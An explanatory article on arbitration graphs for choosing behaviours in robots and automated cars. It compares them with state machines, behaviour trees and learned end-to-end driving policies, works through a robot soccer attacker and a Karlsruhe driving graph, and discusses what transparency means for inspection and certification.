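# Arbitration graphs for behaviour selection in autonomous driving, and how their transparency compares with learned driving policies

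## How a self-driving car chooses what to do, and what inspecting the choice means

An arbitration graph is a structure for deciding what a robot or an automated vehicle does next. Its designers divide the task into small behaviour components, such as following a lane or parking, each with a condition that determines whether it is currently applicable. Simple nodes called arbitrators then choose among the applicable components by a fixed scheme, such as an order of priority. The idea comes from robot soccer. Piotr Orzechowski (now Piotr Spieker), Martin Lauer and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany brought it to driving, where they wanted decisions that developers could trace.

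How much such a trace explains depends on the software around the decision. For example, a car is driving in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in its direction. Its route turns left at the next junction, and it may change lanes only within the next 150 metres. A delivery van is 40 metres ahead, moving at half the car's speed, and another car is approaching from behind in the left lane. The car can change lanes now, change after the other car passes, or stay behind the van and risk missing the turn.

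### The modular chain

Engineers have traditionally split this job into a chain of modules. Perception turns camera images and laser and radar readings into lanes and objects with positions and speeds, such as a van and a car. The later modules work from a processed picture called the environment model. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer, 2020) describes a version that contains a lane map, the planned route, the car's own position and speed, and the detected objects with their predicted movements. Behaviour decision picks the manoeuvre. Trajectory planning turns it into a trajectory, a path with the time at which the car reaches each point, and control converts the trajectory into steering and acceleration. Orzechowski's dissertation, *Verhaltensentscheidung für automatisierte Fahrzeuge mittels Arbitrationsgraphen*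 (2022), gives a horizon of about 5 to 20 seconds for planning a manoeuvre, while control works in steps of milliseconds.

The middle of the chain can be quite explicit. In November 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through a mock town in California, and a car named Boss from Carnegie Mellon University won it. Urmson and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, set out how Boss tested a lane change. The software first computed the distance within which the car had to complete the change. This was the smallest of the distances to the next goal, the end of the lane, the nearest blockage and the point where the car would catch up with the vehicle in front. For a car at speed v₀ and a slower vehicle at speed v₁, a distance d ahead, that last figure is

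v₀ · d / (v₀ − v₁).

With the car travelling at 14 metres per second, the van at 7 and 40 metres between them, the result is 80 metres, so the van sets the deadline rather than the junction. Anyone with the log can repeat this calculation. The software then considered the slots in the target lane. A single car in the left lane creates two slots, one ahead of it and one behind. For each slot, the software tested whether Boss could get there with a spacing of about one vehicle length per 10 miles per hour, and whether it could keep that spacing afterwards. On a road with several lanes in one direction, Boss took the foremost slot that passed both tests.

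*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists the usual advantages of such a chain: engineers can debug it more easily, improve one part at a time and replace a part without changing the rest. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that each hand-over between modules discards information from the original sensor data. If the environment model stores the van as a box with a speed and has no field for hazard lights, no later module can use them to tell that the van is about to stop.

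### End-to-end policies and learned planners

An end-to-end policy is a trained system that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands. Developers usually train it on recordings of human driving, using the error in the final output to adjust the whole network, including the layers that process the images. In the lane-change scene, the car should change lanes if the route turns left and wait if it goes straight on. The camera picture is the same in both cases, so a policy that receives only images cannot learn the right response. Later systems address this by also taking the route command as input. A remaining problem is that errors compound once the policy drifts away from what human drivers did, because it then meets situations that are rare in its training data.

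Guan and colleagues call a driving system end-to-end if its developers train its parts around the final driving task. Many such systems still produce object lists, maps and forecasts along the way, so the term no longer implies a single opaque block. According to *Beyond Planning* (2026), the learned policy's trajectory normally goes to a classical controller, which assumes a smooth and feasible input that the policy does not reliably deliver.

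A learned planner also uses a trained network to produce its trajectory, but its input is an environment model, which in research is often perfect because the simulator supplies it. This difference in input can matter more than whether the planner is learned or rule-based. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compares systems on long routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Three planners that received the simulator's exact state scored 72.0 to 75.1, and the best system that worked from sensors scored 53.6.

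Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, separated the two influences by experiment. Look kept the perception of UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners, none of which learns from data. The test used 436 photorealistic scenarios and was closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle's own actions changed what happened next. Nine of the sixteen scored above UniAD's own planner and seven below. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. With its own planner, UniAD hit a car in 182 runs. The planner was at fault in 31 of these, because the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception. The cause of the collision in the other 151 is unclear, since the perception may have failed or both planners may have been too weak for the situation.

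The ranking also changed with the benchmark. On nuPlan, where planners receive exact object positions and a detailed map, the winner of the first test scored 81.6 on the standard set of scenarios, while a simpler planner that follows the route scored 90.0. The benchmarks also differ in their scoring, so perception may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a learned planner's good result on perfect input is weak evidence about how an end-to-end policy would drive on a wet road, and if that policy crashed, the crash would be weak evidence against learned planners.

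### State machines

For the behaviour decision itself, the standard tool was for a long time the finite state machine. It consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of events Σ, a start state, and a function δ: S × Σ → S that gives the next state for every pair of state and event. A second function assigns each state its output, in driving usually a manoeuvre. (The full definition adds a set of end states.) Three states are enough for a crude version of the lane change:

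| Current state | Gap opens | Gap closes | Change complete | Last chance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow lane | Change left | Follow lane | Follow lane | Wait |
| Change left | Change left | Follow lane | Follow lane | Change left |
| Wait | Change left | Wait | Wait | Wait |

This is easy to read and program. Now suppose the developers add a state in which the car makes way for an ambulance. They have to decide how the car should respond to a siren in every existing row, including when it is halfway across the line and could either finish the lane change or abandon it. They also have to decide which of the three old states follows when the ambulance has gone. With n states there are up to n(n − 1) transitions between different states: 6 for three states, 12 for four, and 156 for thirteen. *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2022) gives n as the maximum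 number of transitions to check when one state is added or removed.

Junior, the Stanford University car that came second in the Urban Challenge, used a state machine with thirteen states, including forward driving, waiting at stop signs, U-turns and parking. The diagram in *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) shows only eleven of them. It leaves out Escape and Traffic Jam because nearly every other state has a transition to them, and the arrows would have made the picture unreadable. *Situational reasoning for road driving in an urban environment* (2008) reports that Alice, the California Institute of Technology's entry, also used a state machine.

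Grouping states can reduce the number of transitions a state machine needs. *Team AnnieWAY's Autonomous System for the DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, by Kammel, Ziegler and colleagues, describes the hierarchical state machine used by AnnieWAY, the finalist from Karlsruhe. Changing lanes was a sub-state of Drive, alongside following a lane and making a three-point turn, and a single transition took the car from Drive to Intersection whichever sub-state was active. However, the diagram of a hierarchical machine can become crowded. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) examines hierarchical machines that imitate behaviour trees, a tree-shaped alternative from computer games. As with the tree, the effort of editing such a machine does not grow with its size, but by the paper's formulas ten actions need about 357 graphical elements, against 69 for the tree. The trouble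 with state machines therefore depends partly on how people build them, though the tidier designs are harder to read.

Orzechowski also objects that such a machine is hard to inspect because its present state depends on the events that led to it. A developer who wants to know why the car is in Wait has to record those events and retrace them step by step. Orzechowski compares the transitions to the "goto" jumps that programmers gave up because they made code hard to follow.

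### Building from the bottom up

A different line of design began with a robot that wandered around a laboratory. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that in the mid-1980s most artificial intelligence researchers assumed a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system, connected in sequence. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that such a robot could do nothing until every system was built, and that changing one system could force changes in its neighbours.

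Brooks divided the problem by competence instead. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, level 2 heads for places that look reachable, level 3 builds a map, and so on up to level 7. Engineers build and debug level 0 as a complete control system and never alter it again. They then add level 1, which can read level 0's data and replace some of its internal signals while level 0 keeps running. The design is called the subsumption architecture because higher layers can replace signals in lower ones. If a higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the lower ones still control the robot, though less capably. A car built this way would keep its distance and stay in its lane even if the lane-change layer failed.

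Each of Brooks's modules is itself a small state machine, but no single table has to cover the whole robot. However, a higher layer interferes with the internal wiring of a lower one, so the higher layer's designer has to know that wiring. Arbitration graphs are still built up from simple behaviours, but without this interference. The driving version also keeps the environment model, so the components do not read the sensors directly.

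### What "transparent" can mean

People use "transparency" for several properties that need not occur together. One is that a person can see why the software selected an option. If the car stayed behind a van, for example, a log might show that the gap to the car behind was 9 metres when the required minimum was 14. Orzechowski and colleagues call this property explainability.

It is harder to see why a trajectory has its shape, and only partly because of learning. The most successful of Look's planners minimises a sum of costs for comfort, speed, distance from the path and closeness to other road users. This problem has many local solutions, so the solver starts from several initial guesses and returns the collision-free result with the lowest total cost. A developer can print the costs of each candidate, but the printout will omit any better trajectory that the solver did not reach from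 those guesses. A trained network has no such list of costs unless its designers built one in.

UniAD's intermediate outputs, such as detections and forecasts, can be shown on a screen, but its trajectory may not follow from them, even though a viewer may assume it does. In one of Look's scenarios, a car stands 20 metres ahead and UniAD's perception detects it. The best textbook planner uses that detection to steer around the car, but UniAD's own planner drives on and hits it after four seconds. Standard tests would not have revealed this kind of gap. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding that removing the perception input altogether left scores almost unchanged in open-loop tests, which compare a planned trajectory with the one a human drove but never carry out the plan.

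The remaining property is that a reader can know in advance what the system can and cannot do. The lane-change component of Orzechowski and colleagues may start only if the distance and the time to collision exceed fixed minimums for both the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest one behind in the target lane. A reader of the code learns this before the car drives. However, the limit applies to the environment model and only indirectly to the road. At one stop sign in the Urban Challenge, Junior began to pull up alongside a waiting car because its software had not registered that car as being in the lane. The diagram of a readable design can also be incomplete. The two states missing from Junior's diagram let the car disregard traffic rules, and a safety inspector would presumably want to see those states first.

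### Correcting a fault

Finding a fault is of limited use if developers cannot repair it without causing another. Orzechowski argues that developers can influence machine-learned behaviour only indirectly, so a correction for one situation may change what the system does in others, and that classical architectures can reduce or remove this coupling. They do not do so automatically, and a hand-written system can have the same side effects that critics expect of learned ones, as Junior's did in the Urban Challenge. During qualification, the car merged too timidly, so the team lowered the distance thresholds for merging. In the race, it then turned left in front of a robot moving at 20 miles per hour, with so small a gap that the organisers' safety drivers paused the other vehicle. Montemerlo and colleagues concluded that the new thresholds were too low for merging at higher speeds, so they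 could identify the specific numbers responsible, which is the advantage over a learned system.

Oversight means that people can watch what a system does, set limits on it, and step in or change it when it goes wrong. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or other independent body, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. A log of selected options is useful for oversight but of little use for certification, which concerns situations that have not yet occurred and so depends on tests and on limits that hold in advance. Corrections matter to both because each one casts doubt on earlier evidence. After changing Junior's thresholds, its team would have had to repeat the merging tests at every speed. It is much harder to say which tests would be enough for a retrained end-to-end policy.

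## A robot soccer attacker: how an arbitration graph works

In the Middle Size League of RoboCup, a yearly robot competition, two teams of five wheeled robots play soccer for 30 minutes without human control. The Brainstormers Tribots, who began at the University of Dortmund and soon moved to Osnabrück, competed in the league from 2003 to 2008 and won the world championship in 2006 and 2007. *Cognitive concepts in autonomous soccer playing robots* (Lauer, Hafner and colleagues, 2010) describes the ideas behind the team's software, including the behaviour-selection scheme that arbitration graphs developed from.

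The team's competition titles are weak evidence for that scheme. Lauer and Riedmiller, in *Participating in Autonomous Robot Competitions*, call the team's first control software, from 2003, a kludge. The team used an interim version in 2004 and a modular framework from 2005. But it had already won the German Open with the interim version, and it was also improving its robots and their perception over the same years.

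According to Orzechowski, the designers wanted a new structure because they needed short reaction times, tactics they could assemble from simple parts, and room for planned and learned skills in the same program. Welker and Riedmiller, in *Brainstormers-Tribots / openTribot*, add that arbitration let the team avoid complicated state machines.

### Four skills and their conditions

Orzechowski's example is an attacker with four skills. Each skill is a behaviour component, and two arbitrators arrange them in this order:

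1. Attack: dribble to the goal, then shoot
2. Approach the ball
3. Patrol at the playing position

The top arbitrator, Attack Strategy, goes through the list in order of priority, so the robot attacks if it can, goes for the ball if it cannot attack, and otherwise patrols. Attack is itself an arbitrator, which runs its two components in sequence.

A behaviour component has three functions, and each takes the current situation s as its input. In soccer, s covers the positions and movements of the ball, the robot and the other players. The invocation condition, Start(s), is true if the component may begin. The commitment condition, Commit(s), is true if the component is already active and may carry on. The remaining function computes the command u:

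u = Action(s)

For a soccer robot, u consists of a forward speed, a turning speed and instructions for the kicking device.

Dribble may start when the robot has the ball, and may continue until the robot loses the ball or reaches its destination. Orzechowski does not spell out the conditions for the other three components, so the ones given here are assumptions. Shoot may start when the robot has the ball at that destination, and may continue until the ball has left the robot. Approach Ball may start or continue while the robot does not have the ball and no teammate is closer to the ball. Patrol may always start or continue.

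### One cycle of the algorithm

The software repeats five steps for as long as the game lasts:

1. Determine the situation s from the latest data.
2. From the set O of all options, keep the set A of applicable ones: A = {o ∈ O : Start_o(s) ∨ Commit_o(s)}, where ∨ means "or" and only an active option can report commitment.
3. Choose one option from A by the arbitrator's scheme.
4. Compute the command u of the chosen option.
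5. Execute u and go back to the first step.

Only the chosen component computes a command. The software just checks two conditions for the others, so a cycle stays short even if some components contain slow planning methods. The Tribots robots replanned their path every 33 milliseconds.

The table shows the attacker at five moments of a game. Between these moments, the cycle runs many times with the same result. Patrol is applicable throughout.

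| Moment | Situation | Conditions that hold, apart from Patrol's | Applicable to Attack Strategy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ball is far away and a teammate is nearer | None | Patrol | Patrol |
| 2 | The ball rolls towards the robot, which is now the nearest | Start of Approach Ball | Approach Ball, Patrol | Approach Ball |
| 3 | The robot has the ball in midfield | Start of Dribble | Attack, Patrol | Attack, and within it Dribble |
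| 4 | The robot reaches the shooting position with the ball | Start of Dribble, start of Shoot | Attack, Patrol | Attack, and within it Shoot |
| 5 | The goalkeeper has blocked the shot and the ball lies free nearby | Start of Approach Ball | Approach Ball, Patrol | Approach Ball |

Suppose an opponent takes the ball between moments 3 and 4. Dribble can no longer continue, and neither Dribble nor Shoot can start, so Attack becomes unavailable and the robot switches to Approach Ball. This switch results from the components' conditions and their order in the list, so developers don't have to define a transition from Dribble to Approach Ball, as they would in a state machine.

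### Four ways of choosing

A priority arbitrator keeps its options in a fixed order and selects the first applicable one in every cycle. It interrupts the active option as soon as a higher-priority one becomes applicable, even if the active option is still committed. This is why the robot stops patrolling at moment 2.

A completion arbitrator also ranks its options by priority, but it keeps the active option running until that option's commitment condition becomes false. This suits a manoeuvre that is awkward to abandon halfway, such as backing into a tight parking space. In the attacker, however, Patrol's commitment condition is always true, so with a completion arbitrator at the top the robot would start patrolling at moment 1 and never do anything else. Because the same condition can work under one arbitrator and fail under another, whoever assembles the graph has to know what the component's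 author meant by "may continue".

A sequence arbitrator works through its options in order. It stays with the current option until that option's commitment condition fails, then moves to the next if that one may start. At moment 4, the robot still has the ball, so Dribble may start as well as Shoot. The arbitrator has already been through Dribble, so it goes on to Shoot.

A random arbitrator picks randomly among the applicable options, using weights if the developer sets them. This could make a penalty taker harder to predict. But the same situation can lead to different choices, so a developer who wants to replay a game also has to record the random picks.

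In driving, several manoeuvres may be applicable with no fixed order among them, so Orzechowski and colleagues later added an arbitrator that compares costs.

### How an arbitrator becomes an option

Attack Strategy treats Attack in the same way as it treats Patrol. This works because an arbitrator offers the same three functions as a behaviour component. Its command is the command of whichever option it chooses, and its two conditions follow from those of its options. For a priority arbitrator with options o₁ to oₙ, Orzechowski gives

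Start(priority) = Start(o₁) ∨ Start(o₂) ∨ … ∨ Start(oₙ)

Commit(priority) = Start(o₁) ∨ … ∨ Start(oₙ) ∨ Commit(last)

where "last" is the option that the arbitrator chose in the previous cycle. In words, the arbitrator may start if any of its options may start, and it may continue if any option may start or the last one may continue. The same formulas hold for the completion and random arbitrators. A sequence has to begin at the beginning, so its formulas differ:

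Start(sequence) = Start(o₁)

Commit(sequence) = Commit(last) ∨ Start(next)

At moment 4, Commit(Dribble) is false because the robot has arrived, but Start(Shoot) is true, so Commit(Attack) is true and the attack continues. If an opponent has taken the ball instead, Commit(Dribble) and Start(Shoot) are both false, and so is Start(Attack).

These formulas guarantee that an arbitrator is applicable only when it has something to run. If Start(priority) is true, at least one option may start. If Commit(priority) is true, either some option may start or the one that ran last may continue. For a sequence, the first option may start, the one that ran last may continue, or the one after it may start. A higher arbitrator can therefore choose a lower one without checking its options, and the same holds for any number of levels. The formulas do not guarantee that the top of the graph always has an applicable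 option, but in the attacker, Patrol ensures that it does.

A sequence can start only if its first behaviour can, so a change to that behaviour's start condition can block the whole sequence. For example, a developer might let Dribble start only if the robot has the ball and has not yet reached the shooting position, so that it doesn't dribble to a place where it already is. If a teammate then passes the ball to the attacker while it stands at the shooting position, Start(Dribble) is false. Start(Attack) is therefore false too, although Shoot could start at once. Approach Ball cannot start either, because the robot has the ball, so the robot patrols instead of shooting. With the original condition, it would have chosen Dribble for one cycle and then Shoot.

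A developer who looks at the graph at that moment can find the fault quickly, because Attack is inapplicable when it should clearly be applicable. Unit tests of Dribble and Shoot would still have passed, because the change was local to one component and its effect depended on that component's place in the graph.

### What the arbitrator does not know

Once the applicable set A is fixed, the arbitrator chooses from it without referring to the situation s again. It has no access to the ball's position and no representation of a goal. The behaviour components do all the interpretation of the world, and the arbitrators handle only true and false values. Orzechowski and colleagues describe this as a division in which the components determine how to do things and the arbitrators determine which thing to do.

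Because of this separation, the same arbitrator code can serve a soccer robot and a car. Developers can write and test a component alone, then add it to a graph without editing the others. They can also supply two components for the same task, such as one that plans by search and one that plans by optimisation. Orzechowski and colleagues add that the arbitrators are so simple that formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, "should be possible". Such a proof would cover only the selection, so a verified priority arbitrator could still choose a component whose invocation condition is wrong.

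The arbitrator cannot weigh one behaviour against another, so the developers have to build that judgement into the invocation conditions. Suppose that the attacker should pass when the goalkeeper is well placed and shoot otherwise. The developers then have to include the goalkeeper's position in the invocation condition of Shoot or of a new component called Pass. If they do this often, each condition begins to contain assumptions about competing components, and the components become less independent than the diagram suggests.

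The separation also allowed robots to use learned skills long before anyone applied the scheme to driving. The Tribots group had started building robots to experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves a skill by trial and reward. Its robots learned to intercept a ball and to dribble, and Welker and Riedmiller report that the team used learned skills in tournaments. Their framework let developers replace a hand-written part with a learned one. Someone watching such a robot could see that it was dribbling because it had the ball, but could not tell why the learned controller swerved left.

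Even hand-written components can be harder to follow than the formula u = Action(s) implies, because Orzechowski allows them to store earlier situations and commands or to use randomised methods. A record of the current situation is then not enough to reproduce the command.

Each arbitrator also keeps a small memory of its own last choice, because commitment conditions apply only to active options. Under a completion arbitrator, a component can therefore still be running because of something that happened ten seconds earlier, which was Orzechowski's complaint about state machines. When a priority arbitrator's components start and continue under the same conditions, the selection depends only on the present situation.

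### Behaviour trees

The closest alternative to the arbitration graph is the behaviour tree, which came from computer games. In *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, Ögren and Sprague (2022) explain that this happened because moving and grasping are trivial in a virtual world, so game programmers gave their characters large sets of skills, and reached the limits of state machines, earlier than roboticists did. The widely used game engines Unreal and Unity both have dedicated tools for building behaviour trees, according to the robotics website Robohub.

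The software evaluates a behaviour tree from the root at regular intervals. Each node returns one of three statuses: success, failure or running. A sequence node goes on to its next child only when the previous one has returned success. A fallback node goes on to its next child only when the previous one has returned failure. The leaves are either actions or conditions, and a condition returns success or failure without affecting the robot. As a behaviour tree, the attacker could look like this:

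- Fallback
  - Sequence: Has ball? / Dribble to shooting position / Shoot
  - Sequence: Ball free and no teammate nearer? / Approach ball
  - Patrol

At moment 4, "Has ball?" returns success. Dribble also returns success because the robot is already in position, so Shoot runs. If an opponent takes the ball, "Has ball?" returns failure, the first branch fails, and the fallback node tries the second. The choices match those in the table at all five moments.

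Ögren and Sprague cite a proof that behaviour trees with internal variables can express exactly what finite state machines can. They conclude that a designer should choose whichever makes the work easier. For arbitration graphs, too, the useful question is whether they make the designer's work easier.

### The case against trees

Orzechowski acknowledges that behaviour trees are modular, responsive and easy to interpret. The criticism is that drawings become large because each precondition often has its own leaf, and that safety depends heavily on how the developer arranges the nodes. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, develop this into three contrasts. (Spieker is Orzechowski's present name.)

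According to Spieker and colleagues, a node in a behaviour tree returns a status, whereas a component in an arbitration graph returns a command, such as a trajectory. An arbitrator can therefore have the command checked before it is executed. A behaviour tree also spreads preconditions over separate condition nodes, while an arbitration graph requires each component to define its own. Each node of a behaviour tree determines its own success or failure, which can be unsafe if the developers are careless. Spieker and colleagues instead add verifiers, which are checks separate from the components.

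KIT-MRT's *Arbitration Graphs*, the documentation of the software library from KIT's Institute of Measurement and Control Systems, concedes two advantages of behaviour trees. Nodes that return only a status leave more freedom in how each one drives the motors, and several behaviours can easily share one condition node. In the attacker, both Dribble and Shoot depend on whether the robot has the ball. If each has its own test with a different threshold, one test may indicate that the robot has the ball when the other does not.

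### The reply from control theory

The contrast between status and command depends on which definition of a behaviour tree one uses. Ögren and Sprague define a tree T as a pair

T = (u, r)

where u is a controller that gives a control action for every state x of the robot and its surroundings, and r gives the status for that state. A tree in this sense returns a command as well as a status, and nothing prevents a developer from checking the command before execution. Ögren and Sprague mention other versions in which a leaf carries out its action itself, so that two leaves can drive different motors at the same time. The criticism applies to those.

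Behaviour trees and arbitration graphs also differ less in how they handle preconditions than they seem to. In Ögren and Sprague's account, a subtree's status conveys both whether it is applicable and how far it has got. A developer can drop the "Has ball?" node and put the condition inside Dribble, which then returns failure whenever the robot lacks the ball. A fallback node over such components behaves much like a priority arbitrator, except that it stops at a child that reports success, while the arbitrator skips a finished component and looks for the next applicable one.

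The remaining difference is in what the framework enforces. A developer can move Dribble to another branch of a tree and forget to move the "Has ball?" condition with it. In an arbitration graph, the condition moves with the component. The order of options matters in both frameworks. If Patrol is at the top of the attacker's list, the robot will never touch the ball. But reordering an arbitration graph cannot start a component outside its own conditions. This protects against one common kind of mistake, provided that the component's developer wrote a proper condition and did not simply return "true".

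Behaviour trees have been studied more mathematically than arbitration graphs. In *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*, Colledanchise and Ögren (2014) use control theory to analyse how trees handle robustness and safety. They also trace the trees to Brooks's subsumption and to the older technique of running robot behaviours in sequence. The definitions in Ögren and Sprague show how such results are derived.

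For robustness, take a fallback node with two children. Let S₁, F₁ and R₁ be the sets of states in which the first child returns success, failure and running, and S₂, F₂ and R₂ the same for the second. The fallback node fails only where both children fail, and it succeeds wherever the first succeeds or the first fails and the second succeeds:

F₀ = F₁ ∩ F₂

S₀ = S₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ S₂)

An extra fallback can therefore shrink the set of states in which the tree fails, but never enlarge it. For example, if the robot's gripper fails to grasp a cup with one arm, adding a second child that tries the other arm can only reduce the set of failure states or leave it unchanged. However, a child that returns "running" forever never fails or finishes, so proving that the robot reaches its goal requires further assumptions about each child.

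For safety, take a sequence node whose first child keeps the robot in a safe area and whose second child does the actual job, such as carrying an object. The second child has control only in states where the first returns success:

u₀(x) = u₂(x) if x ∈ S₁, and u₀(x) = u₁(x) otherwise

Suppose the robot starts in the safe area and moves at most a distance d in one time step. The second child can then take it at most d outside the area before the first child regains control. If there is nothing to hit in the safe area or in the strip of width d around it, and the first child can bring the robot back from any point in the strip without a collision, the robot will not collide with anything. This holds whatever the second child does, even if it is a badly written program or an untested neural network.

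This goes further than Orzechowski and colleagues' remark that formal verification should be possible. It also supports part of their criticism, since the guarantee disappears if somebody swaps the two children. The guarantee also assumes that the statuses are correct. If the first child returns success while the robot is outside the safe area, the formulas still hold, but the robot is in danger. Spieker and colleagues have this weakness in mind when they object that nodes determine their own status.

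### Which is easier to read

Ögren and Sprague argue that a well-labelled tree is self-explanatory. In their example, a mobile robot with an arm is executing "Move to object". An operator can follow the branch towards the root and see that the robot is moving to the object to get near it, so that it can grip the object and then take it to its destination. The path through the attacker's arbitration graph, from Attack Strategy through Attack to Dribble, is similar but shorter.

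The attacker needs nine nodes when drawn as the tree above but only six as an arbitration graph, because the graph leaves out the conditions. The tree shows that the robot needs the ball to dribble, but a reader of the graph has to look this up in Dribble's code or documentation. Looking up conditions is easy with four components. In a driving system with dozens of manoeuvres and several preconditions for each, a tree might be too crowded to read if it showed every condition, but a graph without any would omit much of what a safety inspector wants to know.

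In an arbitration graph, a behaviour cannot be separated from its precondition. This is a better argument for arbitration graphs than the one in *Mosaic* (2026), which uses an arbitration graph to combine driving planners. *Mosaic* attributes greater robustness and transparency to arbitration graphs because they encode preconditions explicitly, but behaviour trees do too, and more visibly.

Opinions also differ on how well behaviour trees handle sudden changes. Orzechowski counts responsiveness among their strengths, while Robohub describes them as easy to compose and modify but less convenient for reactive behaviour such as switching modes. There was little experience in driving to settle such questions in 2022, when Orzechowski wrote that only one publication had applied behaviour trees to driver assistance or automated vehicles. Later publications include *Behavior Trees in Functional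 Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

### The library and its display

The Karlsruhe library implements arbitration graphs and has an MIT licence, which allows anyone to use and change the code. It is written in C++ and has an interface for Python, the language most machine-learning researchers use. The library contains the general code for arbitrators and the common interface for behaviour components. Developers write the components for their own robot and connect them.

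An optional part of the library draws the graph in a web browser while the program runs. According to KIT-MRT, it shows the full graph, the active behaviour and, where an arbitrator compares costs, the current cost of each option. The demonstration program plays Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a figure eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. In the scene on the project's page, the components for chasing and avoiding ghosts have a grey background because no ghost is near. Those for eating the closest dot and moving at random are red because a verifier has rejected their commands. The component that keeps Pac-Man in place is green because it is running.

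A developer can tell from this picture within seconds why Pac-Man is standing still. Without it, the developer might suspect the running component, when the fault is in the two that the verifier rejected. In the soccer example with the tidied-up Dribble component, Attack would be grey while the robot stood in front of the goal with the ball, so the developer would know where to start looking for the fault.

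The colours don't show why a condition is true or false. An arbitrator receives only the true or false value, so a grey background on a lane-change component would show that the component is inapplicable, but not whether the gap was too short or the map had no lane on that side. To find out, the developer needs the component to record the measurements and thresholds it compared. After a collision, an investigator needs those records for every cycle leading up to it, because the live picture is gone by then.

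The Tribots software grew from 39,000 lines of code in 2003 to 147,000 in 2008. By then, tools for development, debugging, visualisation and calibration made up more than a third of the code and had grown faster than any other part. Lauer and Riedmiller took this as a sign that complex robot behaviour needs complex tools to monitor and analyse it, even for a team that had built its software from simple parts.

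## The Karlsruhe test route: choosing manoeuvres by priority and cost

The best lane for a car depends on its route, since the left lane is better before a left turn and worse before a right turn. Lanes therefore can't be given a fixed ranking the way a soccer robot's skills can, where attacking is always better than patrolling. When Orzechowski and colleagues adapted the arbitration graph from soccer to driving in 2020, they added an arbitrator that compares costs. They tried it on a simulated copy of a test route through Karlsruhe, and their institute was soon using it on a real car.

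They also changed what a behaviour component returns. While a soccer skill sends speeds to the motors, a road-driving component in the 2020 design returns a corridor consisting of a left and a right boundary, a rough centre line with target speeds, and the relevant vehicles with their predicted movements. It also marks which vehicles the car should stay behind or ahead of. A separate planner then finds a trajectory inside the corridor. A car park has no lanes to form a corridor, so the parking component returns a finished trajectory, which goes straight to a controller tuned for low speeds and reversing.

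### The proposed graph

At the top of the proposed graph is a priority arbitrator called Automated Driving, with six options:

| Priority | Option | How it chooses | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid Collision in Last Resort | Cost | Emergency Stop, Evade Object |
| 2 | Parking | Priority | Leave Garage, Park Near Goal |
| 3 | Cross Intersection | – | – |
| 4 | Urban Driving | Cost | Follow Lane, Change Lane (left and right), Merge into Lane (left and right) |
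| 5 | Highway Driving | Cost | Merge onto Highway, Follow Highway Lane, Change Highway Lane (left and right), Exit from Highway |
| 6 | Safe Stop | – | – |

Merge into Lane, which is for dense traffic, is itself a sequence in which the car draws level with a gap, signals, and moves over once the gap is large enough. The other names are mostly self-explanatory. Orzechowski and colleagues offer the list as a starting point and describe many of its entries in only a sentence or two.

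Some limits on the car's behaviour follow from the priority order. Cross Intersection ranks above Urban Driving so that the car clears a junction quickly and does not change lanes partway through. The diagram shows that no lane change will begin while Cross Intersection is applicable. Parking must rank above Urban Driving because lane following is still applicable when the car reaches its destination and would otherwise keep control. Safe Stop takes over whenever nothing else is applicable.

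### When a manoeuvre may start and continue

The paper gives full conditions for three components:

| Component | May start if | May continue |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Lane | The car's position matches a lane on its route | Under the same condition, which following the lane keeps true |
| Change Lane | There is a reachable lane directly alongside, and the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in it exceed minimum distances and minimum times to collision | Until the whole car is in the new lane or, after an abort, back in the old one |
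| Park Near Goal | The car is almost stationary, the parking space is within a set radius, and nothing is moving within another set radius | Until the car has reached its parking position to within a set tolerance |

The invocation and commitment conditions for a lane change have to differ. Suppose the car is moving from the right lane to the left lane of a two-lane road. Once it is more than halfway across, its position matches the left lane, which has no lane further to the left, so the invocation condition is false. The invocation condition also becomes false if the gap closes, even though the car then has to steer back. The commitment condition stays true in both cases, so Change Lane remains applicable until the whole car is in one lane.

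Later publications describe this condition differently. Spieker and colleagues also require the target lane to stay clear, and Orzechowski's dissertation requires a sufficient distance to the vehicles in it. Read strictly, either version makes Change Lane inapplicable as soon as the gap closes, although the dissertation's text says that Change Lane should bring the car back. The dissertation's list of conditions also seems to lack a "not". As printed, the lane change should continue as long as the car *has* fully reached the new lane, so a literal implementation would end every lane change as soon as it began. A careful reader can find this mistake quickly because the condition is one line of ordinary language, whereas a trained network has no comparable line to check.

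A higher-priority option can interrupt even a committed lane change, as happened to patrolling in the soccer example. If Cross Intersection becomes applicable while the car is straddling two lanes, a plain priority arbitrator will switch to it. Developers using the Karlsruhe software can prevent this by marking an option as non-interruptible, so an inspector has to know these settings as well as the conditions.

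The paper names the thresholds for distance, time and speed but gives no values for them. A reader learns what kind of limit applies but not how strict it is. Orzechowski's dissertation shows how a developer can justify such a value, using the example of a car pulling out of a parking space in a 30 km/h zone. An approaching driver must be able to stop in time. If that driver travels at v = 8.3 metres per second, reacts after one second and brakes gently at a = 1 metre per second squared, the car has to be able to see at least

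v² / 2a + v · 1 s = 34.4 m + 8.3 m = 42.7 m

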